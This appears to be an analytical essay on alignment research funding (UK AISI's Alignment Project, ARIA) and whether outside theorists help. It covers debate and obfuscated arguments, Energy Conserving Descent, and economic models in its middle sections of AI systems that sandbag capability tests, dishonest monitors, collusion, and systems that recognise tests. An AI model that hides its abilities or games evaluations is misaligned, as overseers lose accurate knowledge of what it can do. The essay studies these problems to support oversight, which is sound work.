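A focused programme is easier for outsiders to join, but once they have joined, its needs are harder to ignore. Suppose Ines, the invented sensor theorist, had joined Safeguarded AI with the theorems she already planned to prove. Within months, another team might have tried to use them in a model of a power grid and found that storms damage many sensors at once, while her theorems assume independent failures. She would have had to fix the problem or admit that nobody could use her work. In a broad call, an adviser might notice the same flaw, but no other team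 would be waiting to use her theorems.

ARIA's theorists also had more freedom to abandon a bad problem. Dalrymple expected some to change direction every few months as they learned more, provided they discussed it with him and probably with other teams. That suits mathematics, where failing to answer one question often leads a researcher to a better one.

Collaboration is an imperfect check, however, because eighteen teams from related fields can use each other's definitions, rate each other highly and still produce nothing that an AI developer needs. ARIA partly anticipated this and also planned to look for interest from outside the programme. The strongest test would have come from teams applying the theory to real grids and supply chains, but ARIA has cancelled the second round of that work. Security software will test the tools rigorously, but it may never use much of the theory about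 random physical systems.

On balance, the broad call makes it easier for an individual to carry on working as before, because fewer people depend on the result. A whole field can do so more easily under the focused programme if the planner has chosen that field's methods in advance. However, a change of plan in the focused programme can affect every project at once, a risk the broad call avoids.

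Suppose, as an invented example, that a broad programme and a focused one each fund 20 mathematicians. In the broad programme, a third carry on with their old work, which leaves about 13 doing something new and relevant. In the focused one, only a tenth carry on, which leaves 18, but their work is wasted if the funder drops the plan. The focused programme does better only if the funder is at least 74% likely to keep the plan. If half the work would still be useful after a change of plan, 48% is enough. ARIA's experience looks more like this last case, because it kept the theory when it dropped the machine learning.

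A funder can also borrow from the other model. The Alignment Project could have copied ARIA's question about applicants' normal research, or NSF's requirement to test each guarantee, and still accepted ideas from any discipline. ARIA's question would add perhaps a paragraph to each application form. NSF's requirement would take more work and would rule out some pure theory, so it suits a call for mathematicians only if they can bring in a partner to do the testing.

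## Do entrants do relevant work or relabel what they already did?

ARIA asked applicants how their projects differed from what they would normally do next, and NSF required experiments for its larger grants. The Alignment Project required neither, so the best way to find out whether its entrants changed their research is to read what they proposed and what they have published since.

### Why scientists relabel

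A scientist who needs money can change the research or, much more easily, change only its description. For *The Art of Getting Funded* (2006), Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made them more dependent on outside grants. Their strategies for choosing funders and adapting their work to suit them differed between the two countries, and between top scientists and the rest. Adapting also affected the research itself, including its quality and how innovative it was.

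Later work supports this. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares biomedical researchers in privately funded centres with those in an ordinary department at the same Danish university. As competition for money grew and funders concentrated on fewer specialties, scientists felt considerable pressure to adapt their research. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, cites evidence that researchers who compete for grants tend to fit their agendas to funding programmes and avoid risky projects. A question in an unfamiliar field is risky for a mathematician, so the safest response to an alignment call is to keep the old question and describe it in alignment terms.

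These studies explain why scientists might relabel their work, but they don't measure how often it happens. Much of what Laudel found was real change in the content of research, which is what an alignment funder hopes for. A later review, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023), treats adapting the content as one kind of response, alongside changing the funding environment and finding different ways to acquire or use resources. Relabelling would fit best among the ways to acquire resources.

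Laudel also limited her 2006 conclusions to fields that need a lot of resources. Mathematicians are under less pressure to relabel their work than physicists, who may be unable to run an experiment without a grant, because a mathematician with a salary can usually keep working. But trying to relabel would also take them little time, because the Alignment Project's first-stage form was short.

### What a six-week deadline favours

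Suppose two complexity theorists hear of the call on its first day and can each spare half a day a week, which gives them three working days before the deadline six weeks later. One has a half-finished project on proofs that tolerate errors, and needs a day to explain why it might matter for AI. The other has nothing suitable. She must read about debate, learn which of her first ideas others have already tried, find a question that is still open and decide whether she can answer it. She will probably give up or send in something naive.

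If many outsiders were in her position, most applications would be for projects already at hand, even before reviewers made any selection. UK AISI's invitation also pointed applicants towards their existing work by encouraging a proposal from anyone who saw "connections between your research and these challenges".

The institute could reply that it wanted established tools, and that a researcher with a mature project is more likely to deliver in two years. Its sponsors could also help reshape a proposal, but only after it was shortlisted. A two-stage call could give newcomers more time by asking only for a question at first, as Harvard did in its diabetes contest, and for a plan later. Nobody seems to have compared short and long deadlines for alignment calls, so the size of the effect is unknown.

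### Four tests

Four questions help to separate relevant work from relabelled work:

- **Novelty:** is the question new for this researcher?
- **Specificity:** does the argument use a feature specific to alignment, such as a system that may mislead its judge?
- **Consequence:** would the result change what alignment researchers do?
- **Uptake:** do they use it?

An evaluator can check novelty by comparing the proposal with the researcher's last few papers. They can check specificity by replacing the alignment terms with the ones the researcher used before. If Ines, the invented sensor theorist, replaces "human overseer" with "sensor" and every line of her proof still holds, the proof contains nothing about people or AI. To judge consequence, an evaluator can ask an alignment researcher what they would do differently if the theorem were true rather than false. If the answer is nothing, the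 theorem doesn't matter to them yet. Uptake takes longest to appear. A mention in a list of related work is weak evidence of it, and an experiment that depends on the result is much stronger evidence.

Entrants can do useful alignment work by continuing their existing research. Suppose a cryptographer has spent ten years studying how a weak device can check the answers of a powerful one that may cheat. She applies with the next problem on her list and solves it. The possibility of cheating is central to her argument, and developers use her answer to choose between two oversight methods. Strictly speaking, she has relabelled her programme, since neither her questions nor her methods changed, but alignment research has gained something it needed. The doubt is whether the grant made a difference, because she would probably have solved the problem without it.

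Entrants also do work that is new to them but irrelevant to alignment. A topologist might study neural networks for the first time and classify the shapes that data form inside them, but the answer may have no bearing on whether anyone can oversee the network. Novelty is mainly evidence of whether the funding changed what entrants work on, while the other three tests are evidence of the work's value.

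### A benchmark from debate

Research on debate offers a good example of established theory applied to a problem that alignment researchers found themselves. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving, who had hired her, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block them, until she reached one that she could not block.

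The dishonest debater would build a long, complicated argument containing a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake, and the dishonest one would reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. They threaten the central idea of debate, that an opponent will expose a false claim.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) addressed the problem with prover-estimator debate, where the opponent estimates the probability that each step is true instead of naming the flaw. In a simplified example, an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and one of them is false. A debater who has to name the false step, and can only guess, will be right one time in 100. An estimator can instead give every step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of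 them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument fails to convince. The liar gains little by complaining that some estimates should be 100%, and she doesn't know which step is false either.

The same doubts would defeat an honest argument with 100 fragile steps. The proof therefore has to assume stability, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument that most of 100 measurements exceed a limit is stable if 90 of them do, because a 1% doubt about each one hardly matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* summarises the result as showing that, under stability assumptions, honest debaters can win with computing resources comparable to those of dishonest opponents.

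The theorem does not prove that important questions have stable arguments, or that training would produce debaters who find the winning strategies. UK AISI acknowledges in its agenda that the estimator may also need an impractical amount of computation. In 2026 Irving, who proved the theorem with two others, still said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

The work fails the novelty test because Brown-Cohen had been publishing on debate since 2023, but it does well on the other tests. The problem it addresses exists only because a debater may lie, and the theorem identifies a kind of argument that debate might handle safely. UK AISI used the protocol in its questions for complexity theorists and cognitive scientists and recommended the paper to economists, but this is not independent uptake because Irving was then the institute's chief scientist. *When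 Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* is more independent evidence. It addresses the risk that an honest debater might disclose information it should not, which would remain even if judges could reach the right verdict. If work this close to the field's main concerns has produced a conditional theorem, it would be unfair to expect more from newcomers within eight months of their awards.

### Energy Conserving Descent

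Silverstein and Ganguli's test of Energy Conserving Descent is a harder case, because the method is several years older than the call.

A model's error can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the model's parameters. Most training methods act like a ball that loses energy to friction and stops in some valley, and small details of the run can determine which one. In Energy Conserving Descent, the ball never loses energy. It moves so chaotically that its starting point stops affecting where it is likely to be, so physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each region. An ordinary ball without friction would rush through the valleys, so Silverstein and De Luca chose laws of motion that slow it down where the error is low and make it spend most of its time there.

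The idea came from physics. *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI* (2022), the first paper on the method, credits earlier work by Dan Roberts, Josh Batson and Yoni Kahn that connected optimisation with cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion of the early universe. A Simons Foundation programme on inflationary cosmology and a physics grant from the US National Science Foundation partly funded the paper. Kahn later received one of the Canadian alignment grants, so funders of cosmology and of alignment have supported the same line of research. This is not a fault in itself, since a general method can have several uses.

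The next paper, *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein, 2023), was about training models well. It compared a new version of Energy Conserving Descent with three popular training methods on a wide range of problems, and the new version matched or beat the best of them on each one. The abstract also claims control over the distribution of results, so predictability was already part of the research programme, but it doesn't mention alignment.

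| Aim in UK AISI's description of the grant | Relation to the earlier work |
|---|---|
| Training outcomes that follow a known probability distribution | Already claimed by 2023 |
| Tests at a meaningful scale | Extends the 2023 comparisons |
| A change to the model's attention blocks for speed and performance | Familiar goal, applied to a specific part of modern models |
| Steering training towards complex, aligned solutions | New compared with the 2023 abstract |

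Even the change to the attention blocks probably serves predictability as well as speed. These blocks compare two lists of numbers to determine which earlier words a language model uses when it processes the next one. Rotating both lists in the same way doesn't change the result, so the landscape has a symmetry. In a frictionless system, such a symmetry keeps some quantity constant, which limits where the system can go. A planet, for example, can't reach every position because its angular momentum stays the same. De Luca and colleagues developed their theory for problems with no symmetries, and the funded project has "symmetry breaking" in its title. Removing the symmetry should help the ball explore freely, as the theory requires.

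Most of the project therefore fails on specificity. The exception is steering, because a model that fits its training examples for the wrong reason is a central concern of alignment research.

Predicting which solution a model will reach is also easier than changing it. Suppose developers train a model to recognise cows, and every cow in the training pictures is standing on grass. "Contains grass" and "contains a cow" then fit the data equally well. If both rules have the same low error, Energy Conserving Descent is more likely to reach the one whose valley has more volume. In a model with many parameters, small differences in width become large differences in volume. A valley 10% wider in each of 100 directions has 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, times the volume. If the grass rule has the wider valley, the theory would correctly predict that training almost always produces the wrong rule.

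To steer the model, researchers would have to reshape the landscape in favour of the intended rule. In the cow example, they could add pictures of cows on a beach. This is much harder for a model that behaves well only because it is being watched, since nobody knows exactly what distinguishes it, during training, from one that would behave well anyway. If the project makes progress on that question, it will be doing alignment research in the full sense.

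UK AISI has a reasonable case for funding the earlier steps. Current training methods produce strong models, but developers can't easily predict which solution training will find, and UK AISI argues that prediction matters more as models grow more powerful. No developer would adopt a method that was easy to steer but trained weak models, so somebody has to show that this one works at scale. But the same argument could justify paying for almost any improvement in training. A better optimiser also helps every developer, including careless ones, build more capable models.

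A fairly small experiment would help settle the question. The team could train many models on data that fit both a simple wrong rule and a more complex intended one, state in advance how often it expects models to learn each rule, and then try to raise the share that learn the intended rule by a predicted amount. If this worked better with Energy Conserving Descent than with a standard method, alignment researchers would have a reason to use it. This kind of steering is the last step in UK AISI's account of the plan, so it is too early to count the lack of such a result against the grantees.

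### Incentives for an AI that hides its abilities

Bergemann and Morris started much closer to the call's subject than most outsiders, because some of its questions built on their work. UK AISI asked whether their 2005 paper on robust mechanism design could help alignment proposals rely on fewer assumptions, and cited their 2019 survey as a guide to how AI systems might choose what to reveal. Their later work is partly new. Mechanism design was already their field, but in their September 2026 paper with Koh they add an agent whose abilities are also unknown, and which acts in the world as well as sending reports.

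Bergemann and colleagues' model treats an AI system as if it had preferences, though they say this can be mere shorthand for consistent behaviour. A system can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. The designer's rules must make the system report honestly and obey afterwards. They must also deter it from combining the two kinds of misconduct by looking weak during testing and then doing something forbidden once deployed.

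Their example of sandbagging can be put in terms of money. Suppose an AI system buys supplies, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. The system sees the right amount but prefers to spend more. Its owner can't see the right amount and can only set a spending limit. Bergemann and colleagues show that if the owner knows the amount by which the system prefers to overspend, the best limit is £100 minus that amount.

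Suppose the system is equally likely to be weak or strong. The weak version can handle purchases of up to £80 and tends to overspend by £10. The strong version can handle purchases of up to £100 and tends to overspend by £40. An owner who knew which version they had would let the weak one spend up to £80 and limit the strong one to £60. But the strong one could then underperform on the test to pass for weak and spend up to £80. The owner's best choice is to ignore the test and give both versions the same limit of about £71, which is too low for the weak one and too high for the strong one.

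If the strong system is the better behaved of the two, the test works as well as if the owner could see each system's abilities directly. Suppose the weak system overspends by £40 and the strong one by £10, so the right limits are £60 and £90. The strong system would only lower its own limit by looking weak, and the weak system can't look strong.

Bergemann and colleagues connect this to the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all of which link deployment to measured capability. If more capable models are also worse aligned, a rule that gives them less freedom also gives them a reason to underperform. Developers would need to find out how alignment changes with capability before relying on such a rule, or develop tests that expose hidden abilities. Bergemann and colleagues mention adding a little random noise to the model as one candidate. The result would change what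 a careful developer does, so it meets the consequence criterion, at least if the paper's simple model captures enough of the real situation.

The work is less clearly specific to AI, because a skilled employee can also pretend to be incompetent to avoid work. The argument in the spending example would still hold if "employee" replaced "AI" throughout. The economists have added a combination of hidden abilities, private information and freedom to act that suits AI unusually well, and most of its parts date from the 1970s and 1980s.

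Another of their examples depends much more on the agents being AI systems. Two systems each privately see a signal, "high" or "low". Half the time both see "high", and otherwise one sees "high" and the other sees "low". A system that sees "high" should therefore believe there is a two in three chance that its partner did too, while a system that sees "low" can be sure that its partner saw "high". The designer scores each system's report by how well the belief it implies predicts the partner's report. If the partner is honest, a system's expected score is 2/9 higher when it tells the truth than when it lies, whichever signal it saw.

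If lying could gain a system up to 10 units in some other way, the designer could multiply the scores by 45 and make honesty at least as attractive. An employer would soon run out of money doing this, but rewards in AI training are just numbers and can be as large as the designer likes. Bergemann and colleagues present the scheme as a benchmark, and it requires the designer to know what each kind of system believes about the others. The scheme makes honesty one stable outcome but does not rule out another in which the systems collude. UK AISI's agenda lists collusion as a separate problem.

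### A weak monitor with aims of its own

The part of the paper closest to scalable oversight is about a weak AI monitor that supervises a stronger system. The monitor can see how the strong system is biased, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but can't do the task itself. The monitor's aims may also differ from those of the person it works for.

Bergemann and colleagues compare three powers a person could give the monitor: approving or rejecting the strong system's involvement, restricting its actions, or setting its rewards. A monitor with more power can correct the strong system more precisely, but the corrections serve the monitor's own aims.

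In one of their cases, the monitor prefers actions that are slightly too high, by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strong system either has no bias or has a bias of 0.3. Working through their formulas gives these results:

| Chance that the strong system is biased | Best power for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Approve or reject |
| About 9% to 12% | Restrict actions |
| Above about 12% | Set rewards |

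At this level of bias the monitor approves the strong system every time, so letting it approve or reject amounts to trusting the strong system. The bands are narrow and depend on the invented numbers, but the case is still a useful warning to developers that a more powerful monitor is not always safer.

Bergemann and colleagues also design a set of rewards that removes the monitor's influence altogether. The monitor reports the strong system's bias, and the rewards cancel whatever bias it reports. The design also includes two extreme actions that the strong system will sometimes take if the report is wrong. The monitor dislikes these extremes enough that honesty becomes its best choice. The person only needs to know the greatest possible size of the monitor's own bias.

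This works perfectly in theory because the monitor reads the strong system's bias without error. If it misread the bias by 0.05 and didn't realise, the strong system would take an extreme action about once in 20 tasks. With the extreme actions in Bergemann and colleagues' illustration, the typical error (the root mean square) would be about 0.19. If the monitor had set the rewards as it liked, with the same misreading, the typical error would have been at most 0.15. So a safeguard against dishonest monitors can do worse than no safeguard when monitors make honest mistakes. The economists could naturally study this problem next, and cognitive scientists or engineers could help by measuring how often real monitors misread.

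### The missing work on memory

The September paper defers the planned work on AI systems that forget. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) had already explored this idea, analysing a misaligned system that can't tell whether a task is real or a test because it doesn't remember earlier ones. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), the designer can screen out or discipline such a system "arbitrarily well" with enough tests.

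A calculation shows why forgetting could help. Suppose a system faces 100 tests and then one real task, all of which look the same to it, and its developer will discard it if it misbehaves in any test. Because it remembers nothing, it can only misbehave at some fixed rate. If it does so 5% of the time, it has a 0.6% chance of passing every test. The best rate for passing every test and then misbehaving on the real task is one in 101, which succeeds only about 0.4% of the time.

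The calculation fails if the system can recognise a test. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that leading models distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. They suggest that designers could control what a system knows about its own situation. Koh had co-written a working paper on memory in 2025. This part of the plan would be new work for Bergemann and Morris, but it would build on ideas that Koh and the Oxford researchers had before the award. The grant would then have to contribute through new results, such as how much forgetting a developer needs when tests are only fairly realistic.

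### What other researchers have done with the results

The economists' paper was only five weeks old in early October 2026, but it had already attracted attention. The Knowledge Problem blog post *What Transactive Energy Already Knows* describes it as having gone viral on social media, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cites it in one sentence of its related-work review. Neither counts as uptake under the fourth test, which would require someone to use the theory, for instance by training models under the proposed rewards and checking whether they stop hiding their abilities. The economists ran no experiments, and they describe the paper as preliminary and its examples as deliberately oversimplified.

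Two other papers from 2026 credit the Alignment Project. Chen, Kalai and Xi's work on interactive proofs is the clearer case of transfer. It meets the specificity criterion because its checker relies on fallible human judgement. It identifies tasks that can tolerate some human error, so it could also affect which tasks people choose for oversight experiments.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* is about a stage between a model's initial training on text and its later fine-tuning, when developers can add material about how the model should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both published on closely related questions in 2026, so developers already follow the topic. The paper's subject makes it relevant to alignment, whatever its results. But alignment researchers developed the technique, so the paper is weak evidence that the open call brought in methods from outside the field.

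Three papers are far too few to judge a programme of 60 projects, and they are unlikely to be typical. A team with a project at hand can publish within months, while a mathematician who started by learning what debate is may have nothing to show for a year or more. The earliest papers could make the call look more relevant than it was, because confused projects have not yet produced anything. They could also make it look less original than it was, because the entrants who changed direction most may be the slowest to publish. The institute's sponsors could find out sooner than anyone else whether entrants are doing relevant work or relabelling what they already did, by comparing each project's first application with its latest progress report.

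## Can specialists from other fields contribute to alignment?

Some people who have worked on alignment for decades expect very little from outsiders, even in the long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he listed his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, including that a funder could not pay celebrated experts from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. Five million dollars is about eight times the average Alignment Project grant.

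Yudkowsky argues that people become known as geniuses in fields where others can quickly tell good results from bad, and that they may do less well without that check. He also thinks alignment takes a rare ability to notice deadly problems that nobody has pointed out. He says newcomers can't tell good alignment work from bad, and neither can funders unless he evaluates everything for them. In his view, the whole field has no way to recognise progress, so another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

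Scarce talent is a smaller problem for a funder that can recognise good work. Suppose 100 outsiders win grants and only five ever do valuable work. A funder that can identify those five can give them all its later money, so only the first round is expensive. A funder that can't, and renews five grants at random, has a 23% chance of keeping at least one of them.

### Whether the talent is too rare

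Yudkowsky's main evidence for the talent claim is that nobody else had written his list, although he had put off writing it for about five years. He mentions one other explanation himself: some people may have known it all but been unable to write it up clearly. People who thought he was wrong about the danger also had no reason to write it. And researchers often solve problems that someone else noticed, as when a chemist finds a treatment for a disease she heard about from a doctor.

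Yudkowsky does give better odds to very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially if they are still in their twenties. In his description of a world that survives advanced AI, half of the people who would have entered string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. So he thinks a physicist's abilities can be useful for alignment, but he doubts that anyone can use money to find the right physicists once they are established in their own field.

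If he is right, the Alignment Project recruited from the wrong age group, since its rules favoured people with a research record.

Yudkowsky would have more hope, though not much, if a funder credibly promised large rewards for good work once it was done, and kept these rewards separate from grants for people who might do good work later. Such a prize would still need a judge, but the judge could wait several years until other researchers had tried to use the result, while a grant reviewer has only a proposal. As in any contest, entrants would risk working unpaid, which favours mathematicians who already have a salary.

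### Why researchers choose easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth is almost as pessimistic about the field but much more hopeful about outsiders. Wentworth, a critic of mainstream alignment work, compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He blames selection first. For example, two new graduates might get short grants. One works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, realises after a few months that she has made no headway, and leaves for another subject. The other works on debate and has some small results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his results matter. Over time, the field fills with people like him.

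Wentworth's second explanation is that people flinch from hard problems. A newcomer might notice that a powerful AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it and hide evidence of a problem. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to a simpler version of the problem. Afterwards she finds a reason why the simpler version is useful.

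Both explanations could apply to the Alignment Project. It describes debate, Wentworth's example of an easy topic, in more detail than most other topics, and it normally pays grantees after they report on agreed milestones. A mathematician who discovers that a problem is hopeless has learned something but may have little to report. UK AISI partly avoids this by asking for proofs that certain methods cannot work, which grantees can report as results.

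Wentworth thinks the main cause is recruitment through student clubs of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can. These clubs mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks progress on the hard problems takes roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and that nothing replaces years of technical study. He says physicists tend to see a way to approach alignment once they understand what makes it hard. A call that reaches experienced theorists is therefore close to what he wants, except that he would have them form a community mostly separate from the present field. The Alignment Project does nearly the opposite by pairing newcomers with advisers from the institute.

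His evidence is thin. He assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and his confidence in physicists comes from his own experience. He points to the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, but they had chosen to attend, so they are weak evidence about physicists in general. On the forum LessWrong, one later reviewer of the essay accused him of getting facts wrong about the technical background of newcomers in one training programme, and argued that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. A more favourable reviewer still thought that researchers with good judgement could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

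### The value of approaches that fail for different reasons

Geoffrey Irving's case for outsiders starts with his claim, made to 80,000 Hours, that AI companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked in machine learning for decades. He doubts that experiments will still work once AI systems are more capable than people, since companies can only experiment on the systems they have.

Irving gave the example of a model his team at DeepMind had in about 2022, which answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it stayed careful with factual questions but was quite willing to write racist poems. Its good behaviour had not carried over to a new kind of task, and Irving worries that good behaviour may not carry over to far more capable systems.

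Theorists can study debates between very capable AI systems before anyone builds those systems. Current models become much less accurate after a few turns of debate, so experiments with them show little about a debate of several hundred turns. A theorist can write a simple mathematical model of two very capable debaters and ask which rules would let the honest one win. The result may depend on assumptions that real systems don't satisfy, but it can rule out some methods and suggest what to test.

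*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the opposite view. Nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks, and the essay predicts that alignment will be solved the same way. Irving accepts that the companies may be right. His argument requires only that there is a reasonable chance they are wrong and that few other people are doing the work that would then be needed.

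OpenAI makes a similar argument for its contribution to the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It says its own researchers are best placed to do work that depends on its most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It wants outsiders to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working as models grew.

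An outsider's method whose failures are uncorrelated with those of a company's main method can be worth funding even if it is clearly worse. Suppose the main method has a 30% chance of failing on very capable systems. A second method with the same chance of failing adds nothing if it always fails when the first does. A method that has a 60% chance of failing, but for unrelated reasons, cuts the chance that both fail to 18%.

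But each approach needs some real chance of success. If 60 independent projects each had a 1% chance of solving an important problem, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 45%. At 0.1% each, it would be under 6%. Yudkowsky would presumably put the figure even lower and add that nobody could tell which project had succeeded.

Murfet, a mathematician who moved into alignment, made a different argument in an online comment. He pointed out that academics and their students will publish something anyway, and asked whether his readers would prefer that to be alignment research or work that makes AI more capable. This argument is strongest for machine learning researchers, whose usual work may speed up AI, and weaker for number theorists, whose usual work does alignment no harm. Murfet also thinks the field can't grow by several orders of magnitude without many existing academics,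 including mathematicians and physicists.

### Mentors and well-posed questions

UK AISI tried to help newcomers by giving them advisers and precise questions. A precise question can restore the quick feedback mathematicians are used to, because other theorists can check an answer without knowing anything about alignment. This addresses the part of Yudkowsky's complaint about telling right results from wrong ones.

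It leaves the harder part, judging whether the question was worth asking. Irving now seems to agree that much of the difficulty lies there. In 2026 he and several colleagues founded Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research. They wrote in its announcement that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that people learn which theorems are worth proving through long experience and intensive mentorship. A grantee on a one-year project with an occasional call to an adviser gets little of that experience or mentorship.

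Mathematicians seem to want better questions too. In November 2025, Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised a programme on the mathematics of AI safety. The host, the University of Sydney, said that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but lacked "a clear entry point", and that a main aim was to work out guiding questions with experts' help. UK AISI had published its own list of questions more than three months earlier. Edmund Lau, a UK AISI researcher who had played a leading role in the learning theory part of the Alignment Project's call, answered questions at the programme. Perhaps the list had not reached many mathematicians, or they needed someone to talk it through with them.

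Even good advisers can only help if they know which problems matter. One commenter on the forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* argued that most large problems get solved when a few people with good strategic judgement direct many others who have technical skill. Another replied that even the first people to worry about AI lack that judgement, citing as an example a seemingly obvious strategic point that nobody wrote down until late 2025.

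Mentoring also reduces independence. An adviser who thinks debate is the most promising method will steer a newcomer towards it, and if the adviser is wrong, both will fail for the same reason. A funder could reduce this risk by giving each newcomer two advisers who disagree, or by asking a single adviser to explain what makes alignment difficult without recommending a method.

UK AISI is also losing advisers. Resolution's founding team includes Irving and two members of UK AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and according to the announcement, more of the alignment team will follow. Pfau is the adviser whom Bergemann and colleagues thanked in their paper on incentives. The departing advisers may stay in touch with grantees, and the institute may hire replacements, but many first-round grants still have a year or more to run.

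### How researchers do after changing field

Scientists' work tends to lose impact when they move far from their past topics. This "pivot penalty" supports part of the talent claim, since it suggests that success in one field does not fully carry over to another. Ryan Hill, Carolyn Stein and colleagues measured it in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) by checking how far papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work.

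The measure of distance compares the journals a paper cites with those its author cited in earlier work, and counts less overlap as a larger move. This would misjudge some researchers who enter alignment. A complexity theorist who analysed debate with familiar tools and mostly cited her usual journals would seem to have barely moved, even if her question was entirely new. Another who kept his old theorem and added a page of references to machine learning papers would seem to have moved much further.

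A reviewer for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research in economics and related fields, assessed the working paper in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). The reviewer praised the data and the broad reach of the method but questioned the use of journals instead of fields. The reviewer also thought that the paper did not examine the benefits of changing subject closely enough, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the effect.

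Even if newcomers are much less likely to succeed, whether a funder should pay for them depends on who else it could fund. Suppose an experienced alignment researcher has a 10% chance of producing an important result in two years, and a newcomer has a 4% chance. A funder with one grant and both applicants should choose the experienced researcher. But if every good alignment researcher already has funding, the choice is between a 4% chance and nothing. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers is one reason alignment money is now hard to spend, which brings the field closer to the second case.

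Citations are also a poor guide to the value of alignment research. A young field has fewer people qualified to cite a paper than an established science does, and they have had less time to find out whether it is right. They also mostly cite work like their own. If Wentworth is correct, the most cited alignment papers will be about easy problems, and a physicist who made progress on a hard one might have almost no readers. A theorem about systems that do not yet exist may go uncited for years whether it will turn out to be essential or deserves to be ignored, and citations can't show which until somebody builds the systems.

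The size of the penalty among biologists or engineers is therefore weak evidence of how entrants to alignment will do. Yudkowsky could accept that the penalty exists and argue that it is far larger in alignment, because biologists who change subject can at least find out when their experiments fail. A supporter of open calls could argue that it is smaller for mathematicians, because they bring their methods with them.

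### How a pure mathematician came to alignment

Daniel Murfet was a tenured mathematician at the University of Melbourne, trained in algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes formed by the solutions of polynomial equations. According to the profile *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, a non-profit that applies mathematics to AI safety. He later co-founded Resolution.

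In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an AXRP podcast episode recorded before he left the university, Murfet described what had drawn him in. Friends at UCLA had made him curious about deep learning in the early 2010s. He began to take it seriously as a subject for a mathematician after seeing AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion, and an early paper on scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as they grow.

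Then he looked for a way to use the mathematics he knew. He opened a book in which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe claimed that algebraic geometry was useful for statistics. He thought this couldn't possibly be true and put the book away, but came back to it later. Watanabe's subject, singular learning theory, concerns the places where a model's parameters can change without changing what the model does.

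A toy model shows why geometry is relevant. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the right answer is always zero. The model is correct whenever *a* or *b* is zero, so the correct settings form two lines that cross where both are zero. The crossing is a singularity, and unusually many of the settings near it are almost correct. Singularities in large networks are far more complicated. Two networks can behave identically in training but work differently inside, so one may be behaving well for the wrong reason.

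Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, emailed Murfet to ask how singular learning theory could apply to alignment. Murfet didn't answer the first email, but Oldenziel kept trying. Murfet at first replied that he didn't think the theory was useful, because the alignment papers he could follow seemed far from statistics. He kept reading and talked a lot with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who cared about the problem. By mid-2023, Murfet had sketched a way to study how structure develops in a network during training, by analogy with the growth of an embryo.

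Murfet's reasons were partly personal. He had seen mathematics as a wall that people build together, and thought it worthwhile to add a brick decades before someone else would have. He found it hard to stay motivated if a machine could soon do the same work in seconds for a few cents of electricity. He had already moved towards the mathematics of learning, so alignment was by then a fairly small step. This fits Kyle Myers's finding that scientists mostly take up topics close to their own, although Murfet needed several years to get that close to alignment.

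Murfet came to alignment without a public call. He was recruited through a stranger's persistence, a student and a book, rather than the grants governments hope will attract people like him. His case counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's view that people who need prompting are unlikely to do real alignment work, though Murfet had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on controlling intelligent machines long before anyone emailed him. He is also only one success, and nobody has published a count of the mathematicians who ignored similar emails.

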